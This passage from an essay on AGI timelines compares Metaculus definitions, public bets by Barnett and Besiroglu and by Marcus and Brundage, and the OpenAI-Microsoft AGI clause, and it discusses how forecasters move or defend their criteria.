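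The LEAP panel provides a less selective check. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that recent benchmark results suggest the panel's median expert substantially underestimates progress. This is a good reason to expect benchmark scores to rise faster than the panel predicts, but a weaker reason to move the 2050 date, because benchmarks mostly cover the work that AI does best and an expert could underestimate benchmark scores while still being right about occupations.

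The AI Futures Project, which Daniel Kokotajlo leads, makes forecasts that people can check much sooner. In its *AI 2027* scenario, AI companies update their models more and more often until early 2027, then find a more human-like method of continual learning partway through the year. In his reply to *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Kokotajlo wrote that he still expected something like this, but later than the scenario had said. Dated steps let readers see which part of a forecast is late, long before they could check one that gives only the year 2050.

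### Two definitions on Metaculus

Since before ChatGPT's release, the forecasting site Metaculus has collected predictions of when AI will meet each of two sets of four conditions. A single system must meet all four conditions in a set.

| | "Weakly general" AI | "General" AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Silver Prize, a chatbot award | A two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, and judges who try to expose the machine |
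| Language or knowledge | 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas | At least 75% in every subject of a broad exam, and 90% on average |
| Mathematics or programming | A score in the top quarter of students on the SAT maths section | 90% of interview-level programming problems right at the first attempt |
| Acting in a world | All 24 rooms of the game *Montezuma's Revenge* in under 100 hours of play | Assembling a model car |
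| Forecast in June 2022 | October 2028 | April 2038 |
| Forecast in July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |

The forecast date for the harder set has moved five and a half years closer, while the date for the easier set has hardly changed. The forecasters of 2022 may have judged the easier set well. Another possible reason is that some of its conditions are hard to confirm. One allows the AI fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data, which outsiders can't check for a model trained on much of the internet. Another involves a 1984 video game, which nobody has much reason to run just to settle a forecasting question.

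Neither set fits cognitive labour well. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* argues that the harder definition is too strict because it includes robotics. It also argues that the definition is too lax because it leaves out long projects and original scientific insight, so an AI could meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

Forecasts also depend on who makes them. In 2022, 33 superforecasters used the same harder definition and gave a median chance of only 25% by 2048, whereas Metaculus's users thought AGI was as likely as not by 2038. 80,000 Hours suspects that Metaculus attracts people who are unusually interested in AI. It also notes that the superforecasters answered before ChatGPT's release, which led many people to expect AGI sooner. So far, though, Metaculus's users have had less need to revise their forecasts on this question.

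### A bet that exam results could settle

Barnett and Besiroglu's offer of 2022 put money behind a list of conditions. They bet at even odds that no more than one of seven things would happen before 1 January 2026. Besides the dish-washing robot and the nearly faultless Tesla, these were:

- a score above 80% in every subject of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam
- a score above 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator
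- a score above 80% on the competition-level programming problems in a benchmark called APPS
- a gold medal in a version of the International Mathematical Olympiad for machines
- a training run that used more than 10³⁰ calculations, or hardware that would cost $1 billion.

OpenAI's o1 scored above 90% on MATH in 2024, and in July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores on that year's new Olympiad problems. Except on the strictest reading of the terms, these results meant that Barnett and Besiroglu had lost their bet, although no robot had met the dish-washing condition.

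One of the two had already called a loss "highly likely" in a comment on *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, a forecasting question about the bet. He said that his timelines had been too long, and that he hadn't thought carefully about the conditions or noticed that existing trends would meet them unless progress slowed a lot.

The second reason limits what we can learn from the result. Barnett and Besiroglu picked tasks they thought would be trivial for an AGI, so if AI had managed none of them by 2026, that would have been strong evidence that AGI was far off. But their opponents needed only two of the seven to win, and four were exams or contests with checkable answers. One advance in training could let AI succeed at several of those at once without making it much better at running an accounts department.

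### Ten tasks for the end of 2027

Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI, published the terms of their bet on 30 December 2024. The bet is on whether AI will be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks come in three grades.

| Grade | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film, with its jokes and plot twists; answer searching questions about a new novel; write short biographies without inventing anything; master the basics of almost any new video game within hours |
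| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a client who isn't an expert |
| The most proficient people | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre discoveries; convert published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, by Marcus and Brundage, deals with several problems that spoil other tests. Ten completely separate systems don't count, though some tailoring to each task is allowed. A panel of judges, whom both men must accept, can consult anyone and take months to decide. The judges assess whether a task is feasible at modest cost, defined as about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task, so AI can't fail merely because no company saw any profit in trying. But they would then have to decide what a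 system could do if someone made the effort, which is harder than judging what it has done. A budget of $1 million, though modest for a demonstration, would also be high for an employer who wants one legal brief.

If Brundage wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If Marcus wins, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Brundage breaks even if his chance of winning is

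20,000 ÷ (20,000 + 2,000) = 91%.

The odds therefore suggest that Brundage was very confident, but Marcus would be right to accept them even if he thought he had only a 10% chance of winning. The two men warned readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds. They also promised to donate the same sums whoever wins, so the loser gives up only the choice of charity. Someone who wanted to make a public point might accept poor odds on those terms, so even Brundage's 91% may not reflect what he believed.

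In January 2025, 54 forecasters gave Brundage a 17% chance of winning on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*. At that probability, he should expect to lose about $16,000. The same page shows a 99% chance that AI would be able to answer questions about novels before 2030, and a 90% chance for converting proofs, so the forecasters' doubts were probably about the other tasks and the earlier deadline.

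Marcus (2026) wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, published the day Astra was released, that as far as he knew no AI had yet succeeded at any of the ten tasks. Diario TI reports that three days later he estimated Astra might succeed at one or two. The best candidates are probably the video game task, given Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, and the proof conversion task. But "almost any new video game" covers far more than ARC's small puzzle worlds. The proof task now requires converting all 20 of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. The papers may quote only results that are already in formal libraries or easy to trace back to them. A system that could convert 97% of such papers would fail that test almost half the time.

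A reader objected in the comments that few people can write a prize-winning book or make a Nobel-calibre discovery, and that an AI which could do so would be close to superintelligence. Brundage still needs AI to succeed at one or more of the books, the screenplays and the discoveries, because he wins only if it completes eight tasks and there are just seven others. Most competent office workers would manage the four ordinary tasks, and a lawyer or programmer perhaps one more, so AI could do every desk job in an insurance company and still fall well short of eight.

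Roytburg presents the list as a concrete version of what a well-educated adult can do, and quotes Halperin's view that by that standard "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI". He is right that Astra falls short of the list, but so does nearly every well-educated adult. Marcus and Brundage describe the list as a mixture of two earlier ones, one for AGI and one for intelligence on a par with leading humans. If AI completes eight of the tasks, it will be hard to deny that it is general. A score of seven or less will be weak evidence about office work unless the judges also publish which tasks it failed.

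### When money depends on the definition

A contract between OpenAI and Microsoft has attached financial consequences to the arrival of AGI. Their early agreement excluded AGI from the technology Microsoft could use and left OpenAI's board to decide when AGI had arrived. In December 2024 The Information reported that the companies had also agreed to define AGI as systems that could generate about $100 billion in profits. A company could earn that much from very good programming software alone, and an AI that matched every office worker might never earn it if competition kept its price low.

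The revised agreement that OpenAI and Microsoft announced in October 2025 required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft would receive a share of OpenAI's revenue until the panel verified AGI, but would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032 regardless. The panel was a clear improvement, since OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration. Brockman's remarks about Astra were not a declaration of AGI under the agreement. OpenAI made no formal claim of AGI in its launch materials, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*.

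### Looking for events that would change minds

Opponents can agree on how to settle a bet and still learn little from the outcome. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, by 2100. The worried group put the chance at 20% and the sceptics at 0.12%. They looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates most. By their own estimates, the answer to one of the best questions they found would be expected to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by about one.

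The subject was catastrophe, but the difficulty is general. Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will do most office work by 2035. She says that a month of faultless unsupervised bookkeeping by 2028 would raise this to 40%, but she gives such a result only a 2% chance. If it doesn't happen, her estimate falls only to about 4.3%. Her criterion is sincere, but she expects to learn almost nothing from it. A less spectacular result, which she thought had a 30% chance, might raise her estimate only to 10%, but it would be much more likely to change her mind.

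Criteria of the form "the first time an AI does X" can also be met by work that interests people only because a machine produced it, as the software entrepreneur Steve Newman describes in Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones*. The first published book by a computer program, *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, came out in 1984. Its author was a simple program called Racter, and the publisher presumably wanted the book because a computer had written it. Newman also thinks that the early "passes" of the Turing test, some as far back as the 1960s, were mainly due to unqualified judges. For discoveries, he would wait until several had appeared in different fields, and he wouldn't count any that people found interesting only because a machine had made them.

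Newman prefers tests based on real work, but he found that these also have a flaw. If a test measures the share of jobs on a freelance site that AI can do, that share could stay near zero however capable AI becomes, because clients stop advertising the kinds of jobs AI can do cheaply. A fixed sample of past jobs, like the one in the Remote Labor Index, avoids this problem, though the solutions may eventually end up in training data.

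### Who is moving the goalposts

Newman describes a cycle in which someone proposes a test that supposedly only an intelligent being could pass, a program passes it, and people decide that the test never required intelligence. Enthusiasts complain that sceptics can repeat this forever, so no evidence could prove them wrong.

Patel admits to moving the goalposts and defends doing so. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* he writes that if someone had shown him Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain it could automate half of knowledge work, but it couldn't. AI has acquired general understanding, the ability to learn from a few examples, and reasoning, each of which people had expected to be enough. He thinks it's rational to conclude that there is more to intelligence and labour than he had realised.

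Patel is right that a bad proxy should be dropped. Within the essay, at least, he consistently defines AGI as AI that can completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs. But his record should also make him less confident about his next proxy, continual learning. Laplace's rule of succession, a rough formula for such cases, puts the chance of success after n failures in a row at 1 ÷ (n + 2). Three abilities that should have been enough for AGI were not, so the rule gives a 20% chance that the fourth will be. Patel seems to accept this, since he expects to say in 2030 that AI has made great progress but still needs "X, Y, and Z".

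That prediction is honest, but the complaint applies most strongly to it, because Patel could say the same thing in 2030 after almost any amount of progress short of full automation. Trillions of dollars in revenue or the automation of nearly all knowledge work would refute his view, but both would come too late to be of much use. He could fix this by saying now which jobs he expects AI to be unable to do in 2028, and how much he would shorten his timelines if he is wrong.

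Marcus has changed his criteria less than his critics suggest. An earlier list, which Transpolitica reproduces, had five tasks. Four of them, on films, novels, code and proofs, appear in much the same words in his bet with Brundage, and the fifth was cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. But the bet adds the three prize-winning tasks, so an AI that did everything on the old list except cook would now score only four out of ten.

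People who announce AGI can also shift its definition, by making it easier to meet. NDTV's *Every Tech Bro Loves His Movable AGI Goalpost* complains that the definition "expands on Monday to fit whatever shipped on Sunday". Writing criteria down first helps prevent this, but it is a much weaker safeguard when their author also judges whether they have been met. Forrester, which accuses sceptics of pushing AGI out towards superintelligence, wrote down its own criteria in August 2025: learning new skills, collaborating and building tools. It found that Astra barely crossed the threshold for two of the three and lost what it had learned at the end of each run, but still declared that AGI had arrived.

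One of the two men behind the 2022 bet handled the problem best, by admitting while the bet was still open that he hadn't thought carefully about its conditions and that his timelines had been too long.
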